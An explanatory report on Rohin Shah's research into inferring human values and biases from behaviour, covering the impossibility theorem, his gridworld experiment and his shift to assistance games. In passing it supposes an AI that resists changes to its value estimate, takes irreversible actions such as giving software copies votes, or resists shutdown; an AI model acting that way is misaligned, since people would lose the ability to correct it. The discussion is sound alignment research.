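# Rohin Shah on learning human biases in order to infer human values

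## Why try to learn human biases, and why can behaviour alone not reveal them?

Rohin Shah is an AI safety researcher who did his PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. In his first project there, he asked whether a neural network could learn both people's systematic mistakes and their goals just by watching what they do. He discussed the project in December 2020, shortly before he moved to the AI company DeepMind, on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about research on the risks of advanced AI. He said a network can learn something about people's biases if researchers supply extra assumptions, but he was fairly confident that nobody could learn human values from behaviour alone and then safely have a powerful AI optimise them.

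Shah told Filan that he used to think a superintelligent system would look like an expected utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the action with the best average result by some fixed scale of value. If so, everything depends on giving it the right scale, and watching people is a natural way to find it. By 2020 he no longer held this view, but it explains why the problem seemed so pressing to him.

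### A student and a deadline

The running example comes from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019). A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it at the end and still misses the deadline. Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take the planning fallacy.

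The student has a *reward function*, a rule that gives each state or action a number for how much the student wants it. Submitting on time might be worth 10 and a lost night's sleep −1. The student also has a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, possibly with probabilities. For example, the policy might be to write for an hour three weeks before the deadline, but until four in the morning the night before. The *planner* is the procedure that takes in a reward function and a model of the world and returns a policy. The planning fallacy is a bias in the student's planner, not in what the student wants.

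Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The person being observed is called the *demonstrator*. Given the late nights and the missed deadline, an IRL algorithm has to recover the rewards of 10 and −1, which it can only do by assuming something about the planner.

### What to assume about mistakes

The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. In a 2018 interview (Perry, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*), Shah said he did not know what one would infer about the student from this assumption, maybe that grad students like to miss deadlines. He also noted that if the algorithm assumes the behaviour was optimal, it will find a reward function that this behaviour maximises. An AI that optimises that function on the same task will do what the student did, including the late nights.

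Paul Christiano had made the point in more general form in a 2015 essay. He asked how, given unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, one could find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thought even this "easy" version of the problem was wide open. A more accurate model of the person only produces a better imitation. To do better than the person, an AI needs to know which parts of the behaviour to disregard, so the model of the person's errors is, in Christiano's words, "the main affair". Shah's November 2018 recap of the debate, *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, includes the worry that if AI stopped at imitation, economic incentives would push people towards unsafe techniques that exceed human performance.

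So the algorithm has to allow for error. Most IRL work does this by assuming *Boltzmann rationality*, on which any action can occur but better ones are exponentially more likely:

P(a|s) ∝ exp Q(s,a)

Here Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Suppose that working tonight has a Q of 1 for our student and relaxing has a Q of 0. The formula then gives working a probability of about 0.73 and relaxing about 0.27, so one lazy evening is unremarkable. But if the evenings are independent, six lazy ones in a row have a probability of about 0.0004, against 0.15 if the two values were swapped. Six lazy evenings therefore favour the hypothesis that the student would rather relax by roughly 400 to 1.

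Modelling human mistakes as random noise doesn't capture systematic bias, because a bias doesn't average out as noise does. Shah still partly defended the Boltzmann model when Filan pressed him on it. A usable model has to give every action a decent probability and rank better actions higher, and Boltzmann rationality does both without further assumptions. But if someone makes the same mistake every time, he said, the model could infer their true reward only by treating them as flipping a coin that always comes up tails. It is far more likely to infer a reward function under which the mistake was what the person wanted.

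Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans worked through an example of this in 2017. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. Working gives her a reward of −1, finishing gives her some reward R, and there is a tiny penalty for finishing later, so a rational Alice would do the task on day one or never. The real Alice cares about the task but puts it off until the last day. After six days of waiting, an algorithm that assumes she acts optimally apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to R being too small to justify the work, meaning that Alice doesn't care. When she does finish, its estimate of R returns to about where it began, because it can fit the whole sequence only by assuming a lot of noise. The algorithm therefore infers almost nothing from nine days of data about how much the task matters to her.

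Steinhardt and Evans also ran a version that allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. For example, people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days will sometimes, a month later, take the $100 immediately instead of waiting another day for $110. This version never assigned a high probability to Alice being indifferent. One approach is therefore to write known biases into the algorithm, as several researchers have done for short-sightedness, attitudes to risk and false beliefs about how the world works.

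Modelling a bias helps only if it is the right one. Alice may be a hyperbolic discounter, but the student with the deadline instead misjudged how long writing takes. Shah and colleagues point out that an algorithm built around hyperbolic discounting might explain the long nights by supposing that the student enjoys them. An AI acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. This is *misspecification*, using a model that is wrong about how the demonstrator's behaviour arises. A misspecified model can still predict well. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person likes boring work predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days.

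Nobody has a full list of human biases, and any short list will be wrong for somebody. Learning the planner from data along with the reward looks like the solution. Shah described this idea to Filan as throwing deep learning at the problem.

### The impossibility result

Christiano had already noticed that researchers normally train a model by rewarding accuracy, which doesn't help distinguish a person's aims from their errors. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann formalised this problem as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which they presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018.

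Let D be the demonstrator's planner, w the world model and r\* the true reward function, so that the observed policy is π = D(w, r\*). For any other reward function r′, we can define a planner D′ that ignores its input and always returns π. Then D′(w, r′) = π, so the pair (D′, r′) fits the behaviour exactly as well as the true pair (D, r\*). Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

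Excluding planners that ignore goals, which may seem like a cheat, doesn't solve the problem. In his interview with Perry, Shah explained why using a choice between an apple and an orange. Suppose he takes the apple, and each reward function is a pair of numbers, with the apple's reward first.

| Planner | Reward (apple, orange) | Choice | What a helpful AI would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | (1, 0) | Apple | An apple |
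| Picks the lowest reward | (0, 1) | Apple | An orange |
| Takes the apple out of habit | (0, 0) | Apple | Either, it makes no difference |

All the rows predict his choice with certainty, and would still do so if he took the apple a thousand times. But the right way to help him differs between rows.

Some ambiguity in IRL is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward changes no choice. Other ambiguity goes away with more data, since two reward functions that agree in one environment may be distinguishable from behaviour in another. The ambiguity between planner and reward is worse. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows the whole policy, so it has nothing left to learn from watching, and the ambiguity still remains. They compare it to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further premise. They also show that whatever an AI does without resolving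 the ambiguity, some reward function compatible with the evidence makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

In a less artificial case, Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. The hypothesis that Bob values smoking predicts his choices well in any number of hypothetical situations. Most people would still hesitate to say that he values it, because they know about addiction, and that knowledge doesn't come from his choices.

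### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

Results of this kind are common in machine learning, and the usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. A planner that minimises everything the person wants seems needlessly complicated, so perhaps preferring simplicity would rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simple explanations would not solve the problem. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, running the planner on the reward generates the policy, so the policy takes hardly more code than the pair. A few more symbols then turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One such pair is the habit planner with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that always chooses the action with the highest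 immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, which would imply that the student wanted every late night. The complexity of these pairs is therefore within a small constant of that of the simplest explanation.

Favouring short programs also fails to rule out a planner that minimises its reward. If we flip the sign of the true reward and have the true planner flip it back before planning, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer, but the reward function is the opposite of what the person wants.

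Neither step shows that the sensible explanation is *more* complicated than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, for mostly qualitative reasons. A sensible account of a person has to contain a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the account would have to explain correctly why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. And philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour without finding one.

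This is the weakest part of the argument. The sensible explanation may be very complicated, but so is human behaviour, and Occam's razor favours the shortest explanation, however long it is. Suppose the shortest program that generates a person's behaviour consists of that person's real goals and a flawed planner. Every degenerate pair encodes the same behaviour, so it would have to contain that program plus a little extra, and Occam's razor would pick the right answer. Similarly, physicists don't give up on simplicity just because "The universe began empty, and the law is that everything which happened, happens" fits all the evidence.

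Part of the answer is that the sensible pair yields both the behaviour and a measure, for every situation, of how far the person fell short. For the degenerate pairs, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, that measure is trivial because it is the same in every state. Unless there is some short route from behaviour to bias, the sensible pair must be longer than the degenerate ones. The two sides disagree about whether such a route exists, and the failure to find one so far is only modest evidence that it doesn't.

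The flipped reward is harder to explain away. Even if Occam's razor led to roughly the right explanation, the true reward and its negative would differ by only a few symbols. That difference can matter, since if each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, ten bits make odds of about a thousand to one. But its size depends on the programming language, which is an uncomfortable basis for inferring human values. In physics, a pair of cancelling minus signs doesn't affect predictions, because physicists use the whole theory together. Here the plan is to optimise the reward function without the planner it was paired with, so a flipped sign would no longer cancel out.

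People may also not have anything like a reward function in their heads that drives what they do, which would be a problem for both sides. The shortest account of their behaviour would then not divide into a planner and a reward, and someone would have to decide which parts of that behaviour an AI should respect and which it should improve on.

### Shah's reading

Shah accepted the theorem. When he reposted Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, he asked in an introductory note whether machine learning could learn biases and reward together, and summarized Armstrong's answer as "Not without more assumptions." But he didn't think those assumptions would be hard to find. People constantly work out what others want, he told Perry, so they must be relying on some assumption, probably a fairly simple one. Perhaps they assume that others act close to optimally when the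 consequences are obvious, which is enough to rule out the possibility that someone always picks the worst option. Perhaps they also expect more mistakes as a task gets more complicated.

Shah suspected that people mostly use themselves as a model of others. To understand why you did something, I ask what I would have wanted if I had done it, so I use my own planner in place of yours. This works because human minds are so alike, and it becomes less reliable as they differ. Shah, who has lived in both India and the United States, had noticed that Americans often struggle to understand how Indians see family expectations.

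Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue that, since people agree much of the time about one another's goals and failings, they must share *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and people did not get them from observation alone. The difference from Shah is mainly in emphasis, since Armstrong and Mindermann stress that such assumptions have to come from somewhere, while Shah stresses that everyday life shows it is possible to have them. His argument is good evidence that a mind can infer the goals of another mind much like it, but weaker evidence about a neural network, which has no human planner of its own to draw on.

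In July 2019 Shah posted a summary of the finished paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and CHAI announced it in *Rohin Publishes “Learning Biases and Rewards Simultaneously”* (2019). He explained that he had started the project suspecting that the impossibility result was a problem only in theory. It reminded him of the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, which show that no method does well on every conceivable problem but which rarely matter in practice. He still expected this after the experiment, but he had lost confidence in his own solution, which was to give a neural network the structure of a planner and let it learn the biases itself.

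## How did the 2019 experiment work, and what did it find?

Behaviour alone cannot separate a planner from a reward function, so Shah and colleagues needed extra assumptions to learn either. They tried to keep these weak and to assume nothing about which biases the demonstrator has.

### The assumptions

Assumption 1 is that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. A planner that ignores the reward and returns a fixed policy can explain behavior in a single task, but no simple planner of that sort can explain behavior across thousands of tasks in which the person wants different things. Shah told Filan that he couldn't define "the same way" formally, because a planner with a separate rule for every environment still counts as one planner. In the code, the assumption amounts to using one neural network for all the tasks and relying on the fact that neural networks tend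 to learn simple functions. This is a strong assumption about people, because someone like our student may plan very badly when scheduling papers but well enough to always be on time for trains.

Assumption 1 still doesn't rule out the flipped reward, because a demonstrator who always picks the worst option under that reward also plans the same way in every task. Shah and his co-authors therefore also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal (Assumption 2a) or that the researchers already know what the demonstrator wants in some of the tasks (Assumption 2b).

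Shah called 2b unrealistic in practice, but Filan mentioned a microeconomics research design that comes close to it by paying people in lottery tickets. For anyone who wants a ticket, two are exactly twice as good as one because they double the chance of winning.

### A planner made out of a neural network

Both versions of the experiment need a planner that gradient descent can adjust. Shah used a value iteration network, a design that Tamar, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Value Iteration Networks* (2016). It imitates value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding optimal policies, which repeats one update for every state s:

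V_{n+1}(s) = max_a [ R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V_n(s′) ]

V_n(s) is the estimated value of being in state s after n rounds, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and γ is a discount factor a little below 1. If one square of a grid gives a one-off reward of 10 and γ is 0.9, only that square has any value after the first round. After the second round, its neighbours are worth 9, and after the third, the squares beyond them are worth 8.1. Once values have spread across the grid, an agent anywhere on it can reach the reward by always stepping to the most valuable neighbouring square.

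Tamar and colleagues noticed that one round of value iteration on a grid uses the same arithmetic as a layer of an image-recognition network. A convolution computes a weighted sum over each square's 3×3 neighbourhood, once per action, and a max-pooling step keeps the value of the best action. Stacking K such layers gives K rounds of value iteration. The weights represent the transition probabilities, and gradient descent can learn them from examples. On 16×16 grids with obstacles in new places, a trained network with this design reached the goal 99.3% of the time, compared with 87.6% for an ordinary convolutional network.

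The same structure can express planning that is slightly wrong. For instance, weights that overstate a move's chance of success produce an overconfident planner. Shah thought his networks could not compute all the biases in the experiment exactly, but could get very close.

### Two algorithms

Let f_θ be the network with weights θ. It takes in world models W and reward functions R, and returns policies. The loss L is the cross-entropy between those policies and the demonstrator's policies Π, which is high when the network gives a low probability to what the demonstrator does. Shah and colleagues combine three kinds of training:

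- Train the planner, with the rewards fixed: θ = argmin_θ L(f_θ(W, R), Π)
- Train the rewards, with the planner fixed: R = argmin_R L(f_θ(W, R), Π)
- Train both jointly: (θ, R) = argmin_{θ,R} L(f_θ(W, R), Π)

Algorithm 1 uses Assumption 2b. It first trains the planner on the tasks with known rewards, so the planner's weights have to account for any mismatch between what the demonstrator wants and what they do. It then freezes the planner and trains the rewards for the remaining tasks so that this biased planner behaves as the demonstrator did.

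Algorithm 2 uses Assumption 2a and needs no known rewards:

1. Generate random gridworlds and rewards, and compute the optimal policy for each with ordinary value iteration.
2. Train the planner to imitate these optimal policies.
3. Freeze the planner and infer a first guess at the real demonstrator's rewards.
4. Starting from that planner and those rewards, train both jointly on the demonstrator's behaviour.

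The last step is meant to change the planner just enough to fit the demonstrator's biases, without turning it into one that does the worst thing possible.

### The test

The demonstrators were simulated agents in 14×14 gridworlds, each with walls and seven squares that gave a reward or a penalty. An agent could move in four directions or stay put, but it sometimes slipped sideways when it tried to move.

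Five of the agents were biased. The naive hyperbolic discounter set off for a large reward but took a smaller one that it passed on the way. The sophisticated version anticipated this and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid the smaller reward. The myopic agent planned only a few steps ahead, so it missed distant rewards. The overconfident agent underestimated the risk of slipping and walked right beside the penalties, while the underconfident agent took long detours to avoid them. The sixth agent was optimal. Each of the six also had a version that chose its actions with Boltzmann noise, which made twelve demonstrators in total.

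Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one gridworld. Algorithm 1 also received the true rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. (On the podcast, Shah spoke of knowing "half" the rewards.) Algorithm 2 received no true rewards for the demonstrator, but had 7,000 extra policies from simulated optimal agents for its initial training. The results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

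Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by planning perfectly with it and measuring how much *true* reward the resulting behaviour earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on whether the algorithm had found the most rewarding square, though knowing about smaller rewards along the way also helped.

For comparison, they trained the same network on simulated agents that were either optimal or Boltzmann-rational, then kept that planner fixed while inferring rewards. These baselines represent the usual IRL assumptions. Because the baselines use the same imperfect network, the comparison isolates the effect of learning the planner from the demonstrator.

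The averages over all twelve demonstrators in the table below come from the paper. The other two columns were calculated for this report by averaging the paper's results for individual demonstrators.

| Method | All 12 | 6 without noise | 6 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Network, assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% | 74.6% | 84.8% |
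| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 89.5% | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (starts from an optimal planner) | 86.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Algorithm 2 without the optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 71.9% | 95.8% | 48.1% |

On average, both learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions, as Shah and his co-authors had predicted. But the result looks less like a success at learning biases when the cases with and without noise are considered separately. Without noise, assuming an optimal demonstrator does as well as Algorithm 1. With noise, that assumption fails badly, but the Boltzmann assumption nearly matches Algorithm 2.

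A researcher who knew only whether a demonstrator's behaviour was noisy, and nothing else about their biases, could pick the better assumption each time. Their average score would be 85.7%, just below Algorithm 2 and about four points below Algorithm 1. So most of the algorithms' gain came from not needing to know in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy. That is still useful, since a real researcher may not know this.

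Nearly all of Algorithm 1's remaining lead comes from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. It scored 98.5% on the naive one and 98.8% on the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for the Boltzmann assumption. This is the best evidence in the experiment that a network can learn a systematic bias and correct for it. Algorithm 2 scored only 75.8% and 77.0% on the same agents, so the known rewards made a difference there. Elsewhere they made little. Shah had expected them to help a lot, because they give the planner ground truth to learn from, but Algorithm 1 did worse than Algorithm 2 on half of the demonstrators.

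### Good predictions from a worthless reward

The 2.6% in the table comes from running Algorithm 2's joint training from a random start. Shah pointed out that rewards in these gridworlds were roughly symmetric around zero, so optimising a random reward function should earn about zero. Joint training without the optimal start therefore did about as well as choosing a reward function at random.

The version with a random start was nevertheless the best at predicting behaviour for all twelve demonstrators. Shah and colleagues measured how often each inferred planner and reward together predicted the demonstrator's actions in new gridworlds with the same rewards but different walls. For the optimal agent, that version predicted 72.4% of actions, compared with 63.6% for the full Algorithm 2.

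This is the impossibility result in practice. From a random start, gradient descent can settle on any pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour. The reward map is then usable only with the planner learned alongside it. Together they reproduce the behaviour, but a perfect planner given the same reward map goes to the wrong squares. A researcher who compared the methods only on their predictions would have picked this one, even though its reward was useless.

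Armstrong and Mindermann had warned in particular about inferring a reward function with its sign flipped. That doesn't seem to have happened here. If some runs had found the true reward and others its negative, the scores would have ranged from very high to very low, but the reported uncertainty is only 3.7 points. Oddly, the result is 2.6 ± 3.7 for all twelve demonstrators. Perhaps the inferred rewards hardly depended on which demonstrator the algorithm observed, though a mistake in compiling the results could also explain the identical figures.

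A method could also infer rewards well while predicting actions poorly. With an exact planner in place of the network, the inferred reward for the optimal agent earned 98.1% of the maximum, but the planner and inferred reward together predicted only 25.7% of the agent's actions. Guessing among the five actions would get 20%. Shah and his co-authors note that high accuracy is difficult because several actions are often equally good. But that is true for every method, so it doesn't explain why this one predicted so much worse than the others.

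### Was the gain really dwarfed?

The abstract's main conclusion is that the benefit of learning the planner "is dwarfed by the loss" from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. To measure the loss, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with soft value iteration, which uses a smooth approximation of the maximum in the update so that gradients can pass through it. For the optimal demonstrator, soft value iteration scored 98.1%, while Algorithm 1 scored 86.9%.

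They give 86.2% as the corresponding figure for Algorithm 2, but their full results list that number under a variant that alternates between training the planner and training the rewards. They define Algorithm 2 as training the two jointly, which scored 88.5%. The error is small, and the exact planner still scored about ten points higher.

A bigger problem is that this comparison uses only the optimal demonstrator, the only one with no bias to learn. Across all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner averages 71.9%, well below both learning algorithms. It does very badly on several of the noisy agents, scoring 8.7% on both the plain Boltzmann agent and the noisy overconfident one. Its scores rise and fall with those of the network that assumes optimality, so it seems to have acted as a model of a nearly optimal agent, and such a model has to treat random missteps as things the agent wanted.

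Those two methods make much the same assumption about the demonstrator, so comparing them gives a fairer estimate of how much the network reduces performance. The reduction is about nine points without noise and almost nothing with it. Learning the planner instead of assuming optimality gains almost nothing without noise and around 40 points with it. "Dwarfed" therefore fairly describes the noise-free half of the experiment but is wrong for the noisy half, at least against this exact planner.

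Shah told Filan that anyone willing to assume Boltzmann rationality could drop the network and would get better results. He may well be right, but the published results don't include the comparison that would test this, which is with an exact planner built for noisy demonstrators.

The noise-free results support a weaker version of the claim. The exact planner scored 96.1% on the naive hyperbolic discounter and 97.5% on the overconfident agent, despite having no model of either bias. An agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals that square's location, even if it takes a strange route, and the score depends mainly on that square. The exact planner's score dropped to 87.5% only on the myopic agent, which often never reaches the best square. Most of the simulated biases therefore did little harm in these gridworlds, so an algorithm had little to gain by learning them.

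Some of the network's error came from its design. Shah's network used 10 rounds of value iteration for a 14×14 grid, whereas Tamar and colleagues used 20 for a 16×16 grid so that information about the goal could reach every square. Shah thought 10 rounds were probably too few for the network to represent optimal planning exactly. At one point, puzzled by how badly it was learning, he worked out the weights for optimal planning by hand and found that his architecture couldn't express them. Adding another convolutional layer fixed this, and the trained network also improved a lot.

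Later researchers found weaknesses in value iteration networks. In *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021), a trained network often got stuck in place. Wang, Wu and colleagues found in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (2024) that the original design's success rate fell to zero in 35×35 mazes when the route took more than 60 steps. One reason is that the design applies the same transition weights everywhere, although moving into a wall is different from moving into an open square. Their version computes separate weights for each square from the map and could plan routes of 1,800 steps in 100×100 mazes.

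Shah and his co-authors expected their algorithms to improve as differentiable planners did, and on this evidence the planners have improved greatly. But Wang and colleagues trained their planners to find routes, and better routes don't guarantee better reward inference. A value iteration network can find good routes using internal rewards that differ from the true ones. For example, in the original experiments it learned to avoid walls by assigning them large penalties.

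### Filan's objections

Filan thought initialisation was a strange way to build in the assumption that people are nearly optimal. Nothing in the joint training penalises the planner for moving away from its initial weights, so the strength of the assumption depends on incidental choices such as step size and training length. He suggested adding an explicit penalty on the distance between the planner's weights and those of an optimal planner. Shah agreed that this would be easier to control and was probably better. He had used initialisation because it was the first thing he thought of and it seemed to work. The 86.4% for Algorithm 2 therefore came from one particular training schedule, and a longer one might have moved the planner further from optimality.

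His other objection was that the experiment assumes the demonstrator has an accurate model of the world and plans badly with it, while many human biases are mistakes about what the world is like. Shah first answered that planning errors were the kind of bias he had some idea how to handle. He added that one can treat a false belief as part of the planner, which would take in the true world model, distort it and then plan with the distorted version. The overconfident agent works this way, since it has a false belief about how often it will slip.

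But Shah conceded that this covers only part of the problem. The rules of movement were the same in every gridworld, so the network could learn one fixed distortion of them. That might work for a student who underestimates every writing task by half, but not for one who has misread the date of a particular deadline, because that mistake depends on what the student happened to see and may not recur. People make both kinds of mistake, and Assumption 1 helps only with recurring ones.

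The experiment's most basic limit is that it used no human data. Shah and colleagues defend simulation as a starting point because it supplies the true rewards to check against and far more demonstrations than people could easily provide. But it also meant that they chose the biases themselves. They produced each one by making a small change to value iteration, the algorithm their network imitates, and real people's planning may not resemble value iteration at all. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) later asked how accurate a model of a person must be for the inferred reward to be trusted.

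## Why did Shah give up on inferring values from behaviour, and what did he turn to?

By the time the paper appeared in 2019, Shah no longer believed in the plan behind it, *ambitious value learning*, which aims to infer from human behaviour a utility function that a very capable AI could safely maximise. A utility function, like a reward function, scores outcomes by how much someone wants them. *Narrow value learning* aims only to find out what people want in a limited domain, or at present. Shah's doubts were mainly about the ambitious kind, and a much better experiment would not have removed most of them.

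### What Shah said between 2018 and 2020

In December 2018, about fifteen months after entering the field, Shah told Perry that he had become less optimistic about using IRL to find a utility function for an AI, "partly because of my research on systematic biases". He had done the experiments by then, and said they showed neither that learning biases would never work nor that it deserved more resources. He described the results as "somewhere in the middle, maybe more on the negative side".

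The experiment was only part of Shah's reason for giving up, and better results would not have saved the plan for him. He went on to explain the general problem of human error and the impossibility result, which would have remained however the experiment came out. He also said that IRL algorithms might one day match people at inferring goals, but that even then he wouldn't be happy to optimise the resulting utility function into the far future.

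When he announced the finished paper in July 2019, he had lost confidence in any approach that, like his, needs a particular structure. He thought researchers would probably do better in the near term by writing specific biases into the algorithm or giving it more information. But he hadn't given up on inferring preferences, and he thought the paper contributed something to narrow value learning. He was harsher in December 2020, when he told Filan that he was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can.

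So it is accurate to say that the results made Shah doubt his method. His reasons for abandoning ambitious value learning came from elsewhere.

### Values for situations nobody has been in

Suppose people can one day run copies of themselves as software. If every copy gets a vote, one person could make millions of copies and decide every election. Shah told Perry that this seemed bad, but that present-day egalitarian values, taken at face value, probably support it, because people haven't thought it through. An IRL algorithm that corrected perfectly for their biases would have the same problem, because nobody has yet made choices about copies for it to observe.

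Shah compared this to *distributional shift*, where a machine-learning system trained on one kind of data goes wrong on another. Human values have been "trained" on the world as it is, and even social media was a big enough change to catch people unprepared. He proposed letting people live in a new situation before working out what they value there.

Perry asked why the AI couldn't keep updating its estimate as people changed. Shah thought that was broadly reasonable but saw two difficulties. An AI that maximises today's estimate has a reason to stop anyone from changing it, since a changed estimate would make the AI pursue something else. And even an AI that accepted updates might already have started something irreversible. For example, it could give every copy a vote, and the copies could then outvote any attempt to take that vote away.

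In February 2019, at the end of a series of posts on value learning, Shah concluded more generally that an AI that produces good outcomes over the long term has to keep using data about people to stay on course. It wasn't clear to him that inferring a utility function once and then optimising it would do that. One could reply that the right utility function would already cover new situations, including how people would judge them after long reflection. Shah had told Perry that this wasn't a bad definition of what we might want, but he didn't think anyone could build such a function.

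### Does a superintelligence have to maximise anything?

The same post argued against the premise that had led Shah to IRL, that a superintelligence must be an expected utility maximiser. The usual argument for this premise is that we couldn't exploit an agent much more intelligent than us, because it would notice its own weaknesses and fix them. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, can be exploited because they will pay a little for each swap and end up where they started with less money. On this argument, an agent without such weaknesses must look like an expected utility maximiser, so we can influence only its utility function.

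Shah replied that *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only spins on the spot maximises a function that gives spinning a utility of 1 and everything else 0. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same trick to construct their degenerate rewards. So we can't tell whether a superintelligence would seize resources or resist being switched off just from knowing that it would look like a utility maximiser. Shah was almost as sure of this as of a theorem, and most of his remaining doubt came from knowing that intelligent people disagreed.

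Shah still thought AI could be dangerous. He expected that people probably would build systems that pursue goals, and he thought a system that explicitly maximised a simple utility function would be as dangerous as everyone feared. But on this view the danger comes from how people choose to build AI, and they could choose differently. This seems right, though it may be less comforting than it sounds, because if goal-pursuing systems turn out to be much more useful than the alternatives, companies will want to build them whether or not the mathematics requires it.

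The old premise also affected how Shah and his co-authors scored the 2019 experiment, because their perfect planner could not check with anyone whether the inferred reward function was right.

### How much does a slice of cake reveal?

Filan asked what learning from behaviour would look like in practice. Shah imagined a magic camera that watches people go about their day without their knowledge. If it sees someone eat cake, that could mean they don't care about their health, or that they gave in to a short-term impulse.

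Filan said that eating cake is weak evidence that a person doesn't care about their lifespan, even if you assume they act optimally, because the same person can also be observed putting on a seatbelt. Shah agreed that one shouldn't infer too much from the cake. But he thought an algorithm that assumed optimality would reconcile the two observations by inferring that people mind dying in violent accidents but don't mind dying of whatever cake causes. Such an algorithm can always add another distinction to explain why someone protects their life in one case and not in another.

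Filan is right that cake and seatbelts don't contradict each other, since someone can value a long life and still think a slice of cake is worth ten minutes of it. But even if we could infer this exact trade-off from years of the camera's footage, we still couldn't tell whether the person is happy to make it or regrets it as a lapse every time, whereas an assistant could ask them.

### An AI that tries to help

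Shah told Perry in 2018 that he instead wanted AI to do what people want now, change as they change, and make sure they stay in control of any power it has. He called this corrigibility, in Christiano's sense of the word. He was also interested in AI that learns and follows social norms, from not murdering people to not smashing a glass in a restaurant for catharsis. Such an AI might develop new technologies but leave it to people to deploy them. Shah admitted that he didn't yet know the concrete details.

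Two years later he gave Filan an example from his own life of how he expected AI systems to handle vague requests. He wrote a weekly newsletter on alignment research, and had once remarked to the two people who helped him run it that it could do with a nicer design. Every so often they sent him a plan and he approved it, and eventually the newsletter had a new design.

Shah thought the *assistance game*, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, was a good formal model of helpfulness. A person and an AI share a reward function r_θ, but only the person knows θ, the numbers that determine it. The AI starts with a probability for each possible θ, revises these probabilities as it watches the person and asks questions, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The reward is the person's, so if the person wants coffee, the AI tries to get the *person* coffee.

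In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and his co-authors contrasted this with *reward learning*, where one module works out what people want and another then does it. IRL is a form of reward learning. On the podcast TalkRL, in about 2022, Shah explained the difference using the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all of them. So it makes the crust, waits for her to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. A system that has to stop learning before it starts acting can't make this plan.

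A separate learning module also can't select for useful questions, because it has no information about what the robot will do. It might ask Alice where she would like to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. If Alice starts getting out ingredients herself, an assistive robot can fetch the mixing bowl at once, whereas the usual IRL system would watch until she had finished cooking and help next time.

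Watching people is still part of this, but a small one. Filan suggested that observing people at a task and inferring their aim might be a fifth of what such an AI does, but Shah said he had been imagining "much less than one fifth".

All of this, however, describes an ideal agent. Keeping track of a probability for every reward function Alice might have takes far too much computation. Shah said on TalkRL that he didn't plan to do more technical research on assistance games, though he would keep arguing for the idea, including at DeepMind. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by a researcher who worked on assistance games at CHAI from 2017, concludes that the games never caught on because they were too hard to apply to large models. Theoretical work continues, as in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi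 and colleagues, but Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues wrote in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that researchers had still only explored the games in simple settings.

### Filan's city

Filan found it odd that so much of the field aimed at AI that would "generically" make your life good. He would rather start with an AI that does one job, such as planning a city. If researchers state this aim, others can check whether their work helps. Building such an AI must also be easier, because one that could improve your life in every way could presumably plan a city too. And you can look at the finished city and see whether it's any good.

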